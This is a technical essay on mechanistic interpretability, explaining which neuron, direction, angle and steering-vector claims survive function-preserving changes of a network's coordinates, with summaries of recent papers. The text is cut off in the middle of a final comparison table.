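h − (w·h / w·v) v

The fraction is the same in all coordinates and v changes as a writing vector should, so the result is equivariant under any D. *LEACE* (2023) derives a good choice of the two vectors. For a concept with two classes, and activations measured from their overall mean, v is the difference of the class means and w is v multiplied by the inverse of the overall covariance. The edit makes the class means equal, and the paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the class means are equal. Among all affine edits that achieve this, it makes the smallest average squared change, whichever inner product we use to measure the change.

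We can convert a trained SAE to new coordinates by applying D to its decoder columns and D⁻ᵀ to its encoder rows. Every feature is then active on the same tokens, but the reconstruction error h − ĥ becomes D(h − ĥ), and its squared length changes unless D is orthogonal. The loss of an SAE trained from scratch in stretched coordinates would therefore weight errors along the stretched directions more heavily, and the SAE could learn different features. Rotations preserve the training objective, although training with Adam could still lead to a different solution.

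Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks by taking the dot products between the activations of every pair of inputs in each network and measuring how well the two sets agree. Rotating the activations or scaling them all uniformly doesn't change the score. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested CKA on copies of three image classifiers in which each neuron's activation was multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 2 and other weights were adjusted to compensate. Each copy computed the same function as the original, but their CKA was 0.90 to 0.94 instead of 1. This was still far higher than the 0.36 to 0.54 between two classifiers with different architectures.

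Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) would have given a perfect score, because it finds the best-correlated linear combinations of the two sets of activations and is invariant under any invertible linear map. This invariance also makes it less able to detect real differences. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues (2019) that when layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure with CCA's invariance generally gives all pairs of networks the same score.

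Kurtosis across coordinates changes even under rotation, which is why Elhage and colleagues could use it to detect special axes. A statistic of one MLP neuron over many inputs, such as the share of inputs on which it is active, does not change when neurons are reordered or rescaled by positive factors. The same is true of Bau and colleagues' concept counts.

### Same predictions, different neighbours

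Researchers often judge which inputs a network represents similarly by the cosine similarity of their activations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tests whether an input's nearest neighbours by this measure depend on the coordinates. Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix D, and multiplied the weights of the final linear layer by D⁻¹. The predictions were identical, but the cosine similarity between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average.

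Cain reports that about 28% of nearest neighbours changed, but this corresponds to replacing only about 1.6 of every ten. The 28% comes from comparing each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. On average, 72% of the neighbours that appeared on at least one of the two lists appeared on both. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave almost the same overlap.

The size of the effect depends on how unevenly D stretches the space. Cain varied the ratio between D's largest and smallest stretch in the CIFAR-10 network. The cosines stayed the same at a ratio of 1, where D is a rotation, but 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour at a ratio of 20.

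Cain's networks had a final linear readout and no normalisation after the hidden layer, so the readout could undo any invertible matrix applied to the hidden layer's output. But hidden layers like these usually end in an activation function, so the altered network needs an extra matrix, as the rotated AlexNet did in Bau and colleagues' experiment. The change therefore isn't a weight symmetry of the original architecture. In a transformer's residual stream, normalisation allows only a ratio of 1, and Cain found no effect at that ratio.

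### What can we measure at each site in a transformer?

Whether a measurement is meaningful depends on which changes of coordinates a site allows. In the table, a quantity is "arbitrary" if some weight symmetry changes it.

| Site | Single coordinates | Cosines and principal components | Lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Arbitrary | Meaningful | Meaningful relative to other lengths in the stream |
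| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Arbitrary | Meaningful after subtracting each vector's mean | The same, after subtracting the mean |
| Output of normalisation, after the gains | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Queries and keys, no RoPE | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | Arbitrary, but each plane is meaningful | Meaningful only within one plane | Meaningful only relative to others in the same plane |
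| Values | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| MLP hidden layer, GELU | Meaningful, up to order | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| MLP hidden layer, ReLU | Meaningful, up to order and scale | Arbitrary | Meaningful only along one neuron, relative to its other values |
| MLP hidden layer, SwiGLU | Meaningful, up to order, scale and sign | Arbitrary | Meaningful only along one neuron, relative to its other values |

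In the residual stream, only rotations and one overall scale preserve the function, so the angle between two steering vectors is the same in every equivalent copy of the network. The scale must be the same at every layer because, as *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) explains, a scale that varied with depth would need a multiplier on the skip connections, and ordinary transformers don't have one. So it makes sense to say that activations are twice as long at one layer as at another.

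A steering strength is meaningful if we express it relative to the length of the activation. Sadeghi and Becker do this by adding a·‖h‖·w to the activation h, where a is the strength and w has length 1. Without this scaling, the same coefficient has a different effect at different depths, because activations generally grow longer in later layers.

In a LayerNorm model, blocks can write any amount along the all-ones direction without affecting the output, but this can distort cosines. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 1 to every entry gives (2, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 0), whose cosine is 0.67, even though LayerNorm removes the added 1s before any block reads them. Subtracting each vector's mean before computing the cosine removes this distortion.

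Whether a cosine is meaningful also depends on where we record the activations. We can double one of the learned gains and halve the matching column of each matrix that multiplies the result without changing the network's output. Cosines measured after the gains are therefore arbitrary, although cosines in the stream itself are not. For the same reason, we should fold the gains into such a matrix before comparing its rows with directions in the stream.

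*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the RMSNorm gains in place and considers only reorderings and sign changes of the residual stream's coordinates. These leave the size of an outlier coordinate unchanged, but the size does change if we fold the gains into the adjacent weights and rotate the stream, so it depends on the choice of coordinates.

Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a 2025 method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosine similarity. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, so they look unrelated. Tripling every key's first coordinate and dividing every query's first coordinate by three leaves all attention scores unchanged, but it raises the similarity of these two keys to 0.8, so they look nearly redundant. KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same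 function.

RoPE doesn't fix this, because each of its planes still has its own free scale. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing keys by their effect on attention instead:

d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the model's queries q

Two keys can be compared by the mean squared change in the attention score when one replaces the other, leaving out the division by √d_head. This measure uses only products of queries and keys, so it is the same in all equivalent copies of the network. If the queries are spread evenly in all directions, it reduces to ordinary distance.

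Some models normalise queries and keys, which makes cosines meaningful just after each vector is divided by its length. The formula in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) then multiplies queries and keys by separate gains. Without RoPE, the score depends only on the product of the two gains for each coordinate, so doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged. Cosines between keys after the gains are arbitrary because this rescaling can change them without affecting the score.

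We can avoid a head's arbitrary internal coordinates by mapping its value and key vectors to the residual stream. A value vector v writes W_O v into the stream, and a key k corresponds to the reading vector W_Qᵀk. Neither resulting vector depends on the head's internal coordinates, so we can compare them by angle, even between heads.

Gradient size also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant rescales their gradients, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change although the function doesn't. The product of a gradient and an activation doesn't have this problem, because the gradient is a reading vector and the activation is a writing vector.

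In MLP hidden layers with ReLU or SwiGLU, individual neurons are meaningful, but angles between directions that combine several neurons are not. Rescaling the first neuron changes the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1), as in the earlier example. GELU only allows neurons to be reordered, so both neurons and angles are meaningful in GELU layers. In the residual stream, angles are meaningful but the axes are arbitrary.

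### A measurement that fails under rotation

Rotations preserve most of the geometry that researchers use, but a single step can still make a method depend on the axes. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, found such a step in a method for checking whether a retrieved document contains the evidence for an answer. The method finds the top principal components of the document's activations and measures how much of the answer's activations they capture. If this score exceeds a threshold, the method counts the document as containing the evidence.

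The method uses parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. It shuffles the values of each coordinate separately across the document's tokens, which destroys correlations between coordinates but preserves each coordinate's distribution. It then keeps the leading components whose variance is larger than expected from the shuffled data.

Suppose the data have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1. Apart from random variation, shuffling doesn't change the covariance, so the largest component has a variance of 9 in both the real and the shuffled data, and the method keeps no components. If we rotate the data by 45 degrees, the coordinates become correlated and each has a variance of 5. The largest component of the real data still has a variance of 9, but shuffling removes the correlation and leaves a variance of 5 in every direction, so the method now keeps one component.

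Karasan tested five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions about financial reports, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. He made five copies of each model with transformed residual streams, using rotations for the four RMSNorm models and rotations that preserve the all-ones direction for Pythia-1B. In his checks, every copy produced the same output tokens as the original model. Testing each copy on the three kinds of text gave 75 comparisons, each covering 100 documents, half with the evidence and half without it.

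In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the documents and the final decision changed for 26%. The changes in number were usually small, with a median of 2 against a typical total of about 39. Because shuffling is random, Karasan also repeated the analysis on the original RMSNorm models with new shuffles. In those repeats, the number of components changed for a median of only 6% of the documents, and none of the 1,200 decisions changed.

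The full method also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, another step that depends on the axes. To isolate the effect of shuffling, Karasan omitted this step and used the same random shuffles before and after one rotation per model. The rotation then left the variances of the real components unchanged, but the number of components still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 documents.

A better way of shuffling can't solve the problem. Karasan proves that no method that builds its comparison data from the activations alone can preserve the distribution of every coordinate, behave consistently under all rotations, and remove correlations. A method with the first two properties would have to preserve the distribution along every direction, since some rotation turns any given direction into a coordinate axis. Together, those distributions determine the whole dataset except for the order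 of its rows, so the correlations would remain. The proof needs the full group of rotations, so it doesn't cover LayerNorm models.

Karasan also tried two scores that use only dot products between activations. One keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance, and the other weights all components smoothly. The transformations changed these scores by less than 0.0000001. To compare accuracy, he measured how often a document with the evidence scored higher than one without it. The median was 0.70 for the first score and 0.71 for the second, compared with 0.70 for the original method, so removing the dependence on the axes did not reduce accuracy in these tests. The average log-probability that the model assigned to the answer, which requires no internal measurements, scored 0.69.

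## When is a claim about a direction a claim about the function?

When Karasan rotated the residual streams of language models, the models' output tokens stayed the same but the measured number of components changed, so that number can't be a property of the function. A result that doesn't change under the rotation may still not be a property of the function, because two networks can compute the same function with different features, and several directions in one network can have the same effect on its output.

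### The four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues turn their rule about equivalent weights into a checklist. They divide any claim about a representation into four parts:

- G is the group of changes that count as mere changes of description.
- M is the kind of object the claim is about, such as a reading vector or a pair of writing vectors, together with the way G changes it.
- F is the procedure that computes the object from the activations.
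- P is the property that the researcher asserts of the object.

F must be equivariant and P must be invariant. If φ stands for the activations, g for a change in G and m for an object in M, this means

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m)

It follows that P(F(g·φ)) = P(g·F(φ)) = P(F(φ)), so the claim is true after the change exactly when it was true before.

If G contains only the change that does nothing, every claim passes. Yao and colleagues therefore require G to include at least every change that the architecture's own weight symmetries can make to the activations at that place in the network. For keys without RoPE, this minimum is all of GL(d_head), so a claim about the angle between two keys fails. A researcher can choose a larger group, and a claim that passes under a larger group is stronger because it relies on less structure.

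A study can also switch between a vector and its direction partway through. Yao and colleagues give the example of a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They added this vector to activations, where its length matters, and separately projected it out, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues treated them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Each use is legitimate, but the two results concern different kinds of object, so they support each other less directly than they seem to.

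### Three claims put to the test

The table applies the checklist to three typical claims.

| Claim | Object | Procedure | Property | Largest group it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 17 detects French | A numbered coordinate | Pick coordinate 17 | It is higher on French text than on other text | Changes that keep neuron 17 in place and don't flip its sign |
| Some direction here carries sentiment | A reading vector | Fit a probe with no penalty on its length | It classifies new texts better than chance | GL(d) |
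| These two concepts are orthogonal | Two writing vectors | Compute a difference of means for each concept | Their dot product is zero | Rotations and uniform scaling |

"Neuron 17 detects French" is not a claim about the function, even in an MLP layer with GELU, because reordering the neurons can move this one to position 402 without changing what the network computes. "Some neuron in this layer detects French" remains true after reordering, so in that layer it is a claim about the function. In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron's sign can also flip without changing the function, so we can only say that some neuron separates French from other text. Even this weaker claim fails for a coordinate of the residual stream, because a rotation can mix the coordinates.

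The claim about sentiment holds in any coordinates, because we can convert the probe to them and get the same scores. It is the strongest of the three claims by Yao and colleagues' measure, but it doesn't imply that the model uses the direction. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A probe can find either kind, and a change of coordinates preserves both.

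The claim that two concepts are orthogonal is a claim about the function in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, but not for keys, values or ReLU layers. Even in the residual stream, it may not reveal anything the model learned, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that near-orthogonality is common in high dimensions for this reason. A more useful claim is that steering along one concept doesn't change the output of the probe for the other. This compares a writing vector with a reading vector, so it stays true under any invertible linear change of basis, which is all of GL(d).

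One objection to the checklist is that training returns one particular set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model we have. Yao and colleagues agree. But a property that varies between equivalent weight settings belongs to these weights and the training run that produced them. To make a more general claim, a researcher has to show that the property recurs across random seeds, and the evidence for that is mixed.

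Passing the checklist doesn't prove that a claim is about the function, either. The minimum group covers only changes that preserve the function at every setting of the weights. Two networks can compute the same function even when no such change turns one into the other.

### Same function, different features

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study how much a hidden layer can change while the function stays exactly the same. They treat each neuron's activity across all inputs as a feature. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that a broad class of weight symmetries, including those that need spare neurons, can only add, duplicate or scale features, or undo these changes.

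A small network illustrates all three. It has to decide whether two inputs, each either 1 or −1, are different:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = A + B − 1

The output is 1 if the inputs differ and −1 if they match. Both matching inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), produce the hidden activations (0, 0).

Now we add a neuron C = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with an outgoing weight of zero. This doesn't change the output, but the input (1, 1) now gives activations (0, 0, 2). Multiplying C's incoming weights by ten makes them (0, 0, 20). The two matching inputs, which used to have identical activations, are now 20 apart, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are only 2.8 apart. The first principal component of these activations would lie mostly along C, although the output doesn't depend on C.

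Duplicating a neuron also changes the geometry. If we replace neuron A with two copies that each have half its outgoing weight, the output stays the same, but A counts twice in every dot product between activation vectors. Unlike positive scaling, this works with any activation function.

The same trick applies to the claim that some neuron detects French. If an MLP has a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, we can change its incoming weights so that it responds to French, provided the layer's input makes that possible. This makes the claim true without changing the function the network computes.

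Wider networks allow more of these changes. Theiss and colleagues compare a layer with a fixed reference, such as brain recordings, by computing the dot products between inputs in each and correlating the two sets. For ReLU networks, the range of correlations possible for a single function grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, as is common with images, these limits are generally −1 and 1, so the same function can look almost perfectly similar to any reference or almost perfectly opposite to it. For 100 images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough for this.

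However, the function constrains some features of the network. The example network computes |x₁ − x₂| − 1, which has a sharp bend along the line x₁ = x₂. As in Yamins and Nayebi's proof, the bend requires a neuron that switches on or off there, so every ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes this function must have one. For these networks, the claim that some neuron switches along x₁ = x₂ is therefore a claim about the function. Theiss and colleagues call such features essential. C isn't essential, because the output has no bend where C switches on.

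How much each feature counts is still open, but an additional rule can settle it. Among all networks of a given width related by these symmetries, we can pick one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. C's weights must then all be zero. For A, the length of the incoming weights times the size of the outgoing weight must be √2 to preserve the function, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are about 1.19. Splitting A into copies no longer changes the dot products, because the copies together contribute as much as the original did. Each feature therefore counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

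For ReLU, Theiss and colleagues prove that this rule gives a unique set of dot products if two conditions hold:

- The network can compute the function using only neurons with essential boundaries, and neurons that share a boundary don't partly cancel each other. The function |x| + 5x fails this test, since it needs a weight of 6 on ReLU(x) and −4 on ReLU(−x).
- There is only one way to divide the work between the two sides of each boundary. For a network with one output, it is enough that the boundaries' incoming weight vectors, with the bias as an extra entry, are linearly independent.

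The example meets both conditions, so every minimum-norm version of it has the same geometry, however wide the network is.

But this geometry is unique only for the chosen rule. Theiss and colleagues also consider minimising the squared activations plus the squared outgoing weights. This can give a unique answer too, but with different proportions, because it downweights features that are large on the test inputs. Weight decay pushes trained networks towards small weights, but that doesn't show that they reach either minimum. The theory is also limited to one hidden layer, so it doesn't cover freedom that arises between the layers of a transformer.

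### One model, many steering vectors

Even with the weights fixed, a steering vector may not be unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the effect of adding a vector v with a small strength α:

new output scores ≈ old output scores + αJv

The Jacobian J describes how each output score responds to small changes in each coordinate of the activation. The vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 form its null space. For any of them, J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer the model in the same way, at least approximately. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

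In LayerNorm models, adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to a steering vector never changes the output. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which has no such direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score how strongly the outputs showed the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

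They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by at most d = 0.25. This is informative only if both vectors shifted the trait by much more than that, since two vectors with little effect would also produce similar scores.

The added vectors changed the models' predictions considerably, although the trait classifiers mostly did not detect the change. In a separate test, added vectors as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did. Vectors in the null space would have left these scores almost unchanged.

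Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores only 47% to 73% as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. If all directions mattered equally, we would expect about 71%, because two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart, so the replacement moves the activation √2 times as far as the addition. Qwen's values, from 67% to 73%, match this prediction. Llama's are lower, mostly because its steering vectors had more effect than random ones.

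The estimate of the null space is also indirect. Across 200 prompts, activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048. But 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions. Later layers might also respond strongly to directions that ordinary activations don't use, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether these directions lie in the null space of J.

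The linear approximation limits the argument in three ways. First, its error grows with α², and steering needs an α large enough to change behaviour. Second, J differs from prompt to prompt, but the proof uses one null space for all prompts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt could affect another. Third, the output has many more scores than the layer has dimensions, so J need not have an exact null space. A direction with a small but nonzero effect gives only approximate equivalence. The trait scores stayed close up to a strength of 3, but that doesn't establish equivalence for the whole output.

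Where the equivalence does hold, the best reply is to describe a steering vector by its effect, Jv, which is the same in every equivalent copy of the model because the changes to J and v cancel. Two vectors are rival accounts of how the model works if they produce the same output through different parts of the network, but not if they differ only by something that doesn't affect the model's computation.

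### Can several explanations fit the same network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which tells whether two bits differ. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

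The researchers also took the opposite approach, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. A match counted as perfect only if copying internal values from one input to another had the effect the algorithm predicts.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four didn't reduce it further. These results show that the usual criteria can be far too weak to select one explanation. They don't show that the network runs all of these algorithms, because a circuit that works alone may not be the part the whole network relies on.

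Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a milder version of the problem in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One of the two-step questions was a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected MLP neurons from a question about the film's main character made the models prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets and found that, for this riddle, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

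Across the three models, the 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

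The neurons' effects roughly added up, so each one pushed the answer some distance towards Simba. If an answer changes once the total push passes a threshold, many different subsets of neurons can change it, especially when the threshold is low. We therefore don't have to conclude that the model has two competing mechanisms. In this case there is no unique set of responsible neurons, though the size of each neuron's contribution may still be uniquely defined.

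### The mechanism in one trained model

In all of these arguments, the function is the thing to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability also aims to explain how a model transforms information across its layers. Two models with the same outputs can do this differently, and that difference may be what a researcher wants to understand.

Theiss and colleagues' networks for the task with two inputs provide an example. Apart from scale, one of their solutions is

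output = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) + 1

For every input with both values between −1 and 1, this equals |x₁ − x₂| − 1, the output of the network with neurons A and B. But deleting the second neuron changes the output for both matching inputs from −1 to 1, which is wrong. Deleting A or B doesn't change the output for those inputs. Deleting a single neuron can therefore distinguish the two networks, even though their outputs are identical in this range.

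*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general pattern that many representations are equivalent if only their outputs must match, but fewer are if they must also respond in the same way to interventions.

Such differences could matter for how a model behaves after further changes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) discusses networks that draw a picture of a skull. In one of them, both the internal representations and the picture's response to weight changes reflect the skull's symmetry. Ordinary training with SGD usually produces two unrelated pathways for the two sides, even though one would be enough. A language model could likewise store one principle twice, so that correcting one copy leaves the other unchanged.

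An intervention has the same result in any coordinates, as long as we convert the intervention too, so the result is a fact about the model. For example, if we reorder the neurons in a copy of the model so that neuron 17 becomes neuron 402, deleting neuron 402 in the copy has the same effect as deleting neuron 17 in the original.

But a true result can still be misinterpreted. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

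Training also favours some implementations over others. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks with Adam on the two-input task, and 296 reached almost zero loss. These 296 fell into six types, in two families of three. In their standard form, the types within a family agree on all inputs between −1 and 1, but they were not equally common. In one family, 83 networks were of the type with neurons A and B, while the other two types had 32 and 25. The other family split into 88, 34 and 34. Researchers can therefore find regularities in how trained networks do a task, even if the function doesn't require them.

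This reply doesn't work for every kind of coordinate. If the optimizer and the architecture are symmetric under rotations of the residual stream, its individual coordinates have no regularities to discover. Even with Adam, no general claim about neuron 17 can follow from its number.

### How much freedom should a causal claim allow?

A causal account of a mechanism still needs a way to match directions in the network with steps in an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network implements an algorithm if, after a suitable change of coordinates, interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

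The main example is a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger and others had earlier failed to find these steps in separate groups of neurons, but found them after rotating a hidden layer.

Allowing rotations also makes such a claim independent of how we store the weights. If someone rotates the residual stream by R, we can undo R as part of the change of coordinates, and the network still implements the same algorithm. This works as long as the permitted changes of coordinates include all the weight symmetries at that site, which is also the minimum Yao and colleagues require.

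There must also be an upper limit on how flexible the allowed changes of coordinates can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly mild assumptions that any network implements any algorithm if we allow arbitrary nonlinear changes of coordinates. In one experiment, they used flexible maps to align untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Interventions on the models matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time.

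Linear maps avoid this problem and include all rotations of the residual stream. But Sutter and colleagues point out that choosing linear maps assumes that models encode information linearly, and some evidence suggests that models don't always do this. So a claim that a model implements an algorithm is informative only to the extent that the researcher restricted the allowed maps.

### Function, implementation and storage

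We can now separate three kinds of claim. A claim about the function is true of every network that computes the same outputs. A claim about the implementation can differ between two such networks, but it survives all the weight symmetries of the one we are studying. A claim about storage changes when we rewrite the same network in other coordinates. Each of the three test claims mixes these kinds:

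| Claim | Storage | Implementation | Nearest claim about the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 17 detects French | The neuron's number is 17 | One MLP neuron separates French from other text | The output depends on whether the text is French |
| Some direction here carries sentiment | The entries of the vector | A linear probe can read sentiment at this layer | The output depends on sentiment |
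| These two concepts are orthogonal | The angle between two keys or values inside a head | The angle between two directions in the residual stream | None, since the outputs alone don't define an angle between concepts |

The claims in the last column don't follow from those in the implementation column. A neuron might detect French even if nothing downstream uses it. Researchers can test whether a particular model uses the neuron by intervening on it. The result is still about the implementation, though, because another model could give the same outputs without any such neuron.

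By this standard, very few claims about neurons or directions are about the function alone. A network with a different number of layers could compute the same outputs without having a layer that corresponds to the one in the claim. The exceptions require a fixed architecture and a function that it can compute only with certain neurons. For example, if the output bends along a particular line, some ReLU neuron must switch on along that line. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems extend this idea to deeper networks, but only for neurons that the task requires.

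## Can the network itself pick out the right coordinates?

A claim about implementation holds in any allowed coordinates, but a researcher still has to choose which ones to work in. We could try to derive axes or angles from what the network computes instead of using the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

### What survives every change of coordinates?

Suppose we can rewrite each layer's activations in any coordinates, even nonlinear ones such as polar coordinates, as long as the change is smooth and reversible. If f computes the next layer from this one, and p and q are the coordinate changes at the two layers, then the function in the new coordinates undoes p, applies f and then applies q, so the network computes the same outputs as before.

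Close to any one activation, the function f between the two layers behaves like its Jacobian J, and changing coordinates in the layers multiplies J by an invertible matrix on each side. This can turn J into any other matrix of the same shape and rank, so apart from its shape, the rank is the only property of J that doesn't depend on the coordinates. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) can become the identity, but the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) can't, because its rank is 1. If J has rank 22, a layer with 512 coordinates affects the next layer only through 22 numbers near that activation, whichever coordinates are used.

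Relabelling preserves slightly more structure across the whole space. For example, if a function has five possible inputs and two possible outputs, no relabelling can turn a three-two split of the inputs between the outputs into a four-one split. For continuous activations, relabelling preserves aspects of shape, such as whether the inputs that share an output form a line or a loop.

Neurons, lengths and angles are all lost. So is sparsity, because some choice of coordinates makes every layer's function look sparse.

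To recover more structure, we have to allow fewer changes of coordinates. The data can justify some restrictions. For instance, a transformer keeps one vector per token, and mixing the vectors of different tokens would hide structure already in the text. We could also reject coordinates that change drastically when a slight change to the network's weights barely affects its behaviour. Or we could allow only coordinate changes that preserve the network's architecture, which brings us back to weight symmetries.

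### Singular vectors of a head's weights

The symmetries inside an attention head don't affect the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, so we can study these products instead of the four matrices. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a workaround for one known kind of redundancy. Singular value decomposition then splits a product into simple parts:

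W_O W_V = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each part i of the head reads the amount of bᵢ in the input and writes σᵢ times that amount along aᵢ. All these vectors have length 1, the b's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the a's. A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 such parts.

If we fold in the normalisation gains and rotate the residual stream by R, the product W_O W_V becomes R W_O W_V Rᵀ. Each aᵢ and bᵢ rotates with the stream, and the strengths σᵢ stay the same. Unless two strengths are equal, these vectors are fixed except that we can flip the signs of aᵢ and bᵢ together.

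W_QᵀW_K works the same way, except that RoPE gives it a different form at every distance. For a plane that turns by an angle θ per token, the contribution to the score at distance τ is

cos(θτ) · x_tᵀAx_s + sin(θτ) · x_tᵀBx_s

Here A is the product of the plane's query and key weights, and B is the same product with a quarter turn inserted between the two. Neither matrix changes under the scaled rotations that RoPE allows, so we can study both instead of a single product.

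In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black called the singular vectors of transformer weights highly interpretable. But singular vectors must be perpendicular, which can hide the features an attention head uses. Suppose a head reads one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), and writes them to separate axes. The product of its writing and reading matrices has these two vectors as its rows. Its singular reading vectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), and its singular writing vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each pair of singular vectors mixes the two features, even though the head reads and writes them separately.

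### Whitening

Whitening takes its geometry from the activations. If they have mean μ and an invertible covariance Σ, the whitened activation is

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

which has variance 1 in every direction. To compare two writing vectors v and w after whitening, we compute vᵀΣ⁻¹w. A change of coordinates D turns Σ into DΣDᵀ, so the result is the same for every D in GL(d):

(Dv)ᵀ (DΣDᵀ)⁻¹ (Dw) = vᵀΣ⁻¹w

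Whitening therefore gives meaningful angles even between keys or values. Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed inner product can do this. Multiplying all keys by c is an allowed change that multiplies every inner product between them by c², so only an inner product that is always zero would stay the same. Whitening avoids the problem because Σ changes along with the activations.

However, the angles after whitening depend on the text used to estimate Σ. Whitening also amplifies directions along which activations hardly vary, including any noise in them. It doesn't choose axes either, because principal component analysis can't rank directions that all have the same variance.

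Nor is it the only invariant way to define angles. We could also compare v and w by the changes they cause in the output scores, which gives vᵀJᵀJw, where J is now the Jacobian from the activation to the output. This is also the same for every D. Suppose the two coordinates of an activation are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1, and J triples the first coordinate and keeps the second. For the concepts v = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1), the rules give very different angles:

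| Rule | Dot product | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as stored | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 90° |
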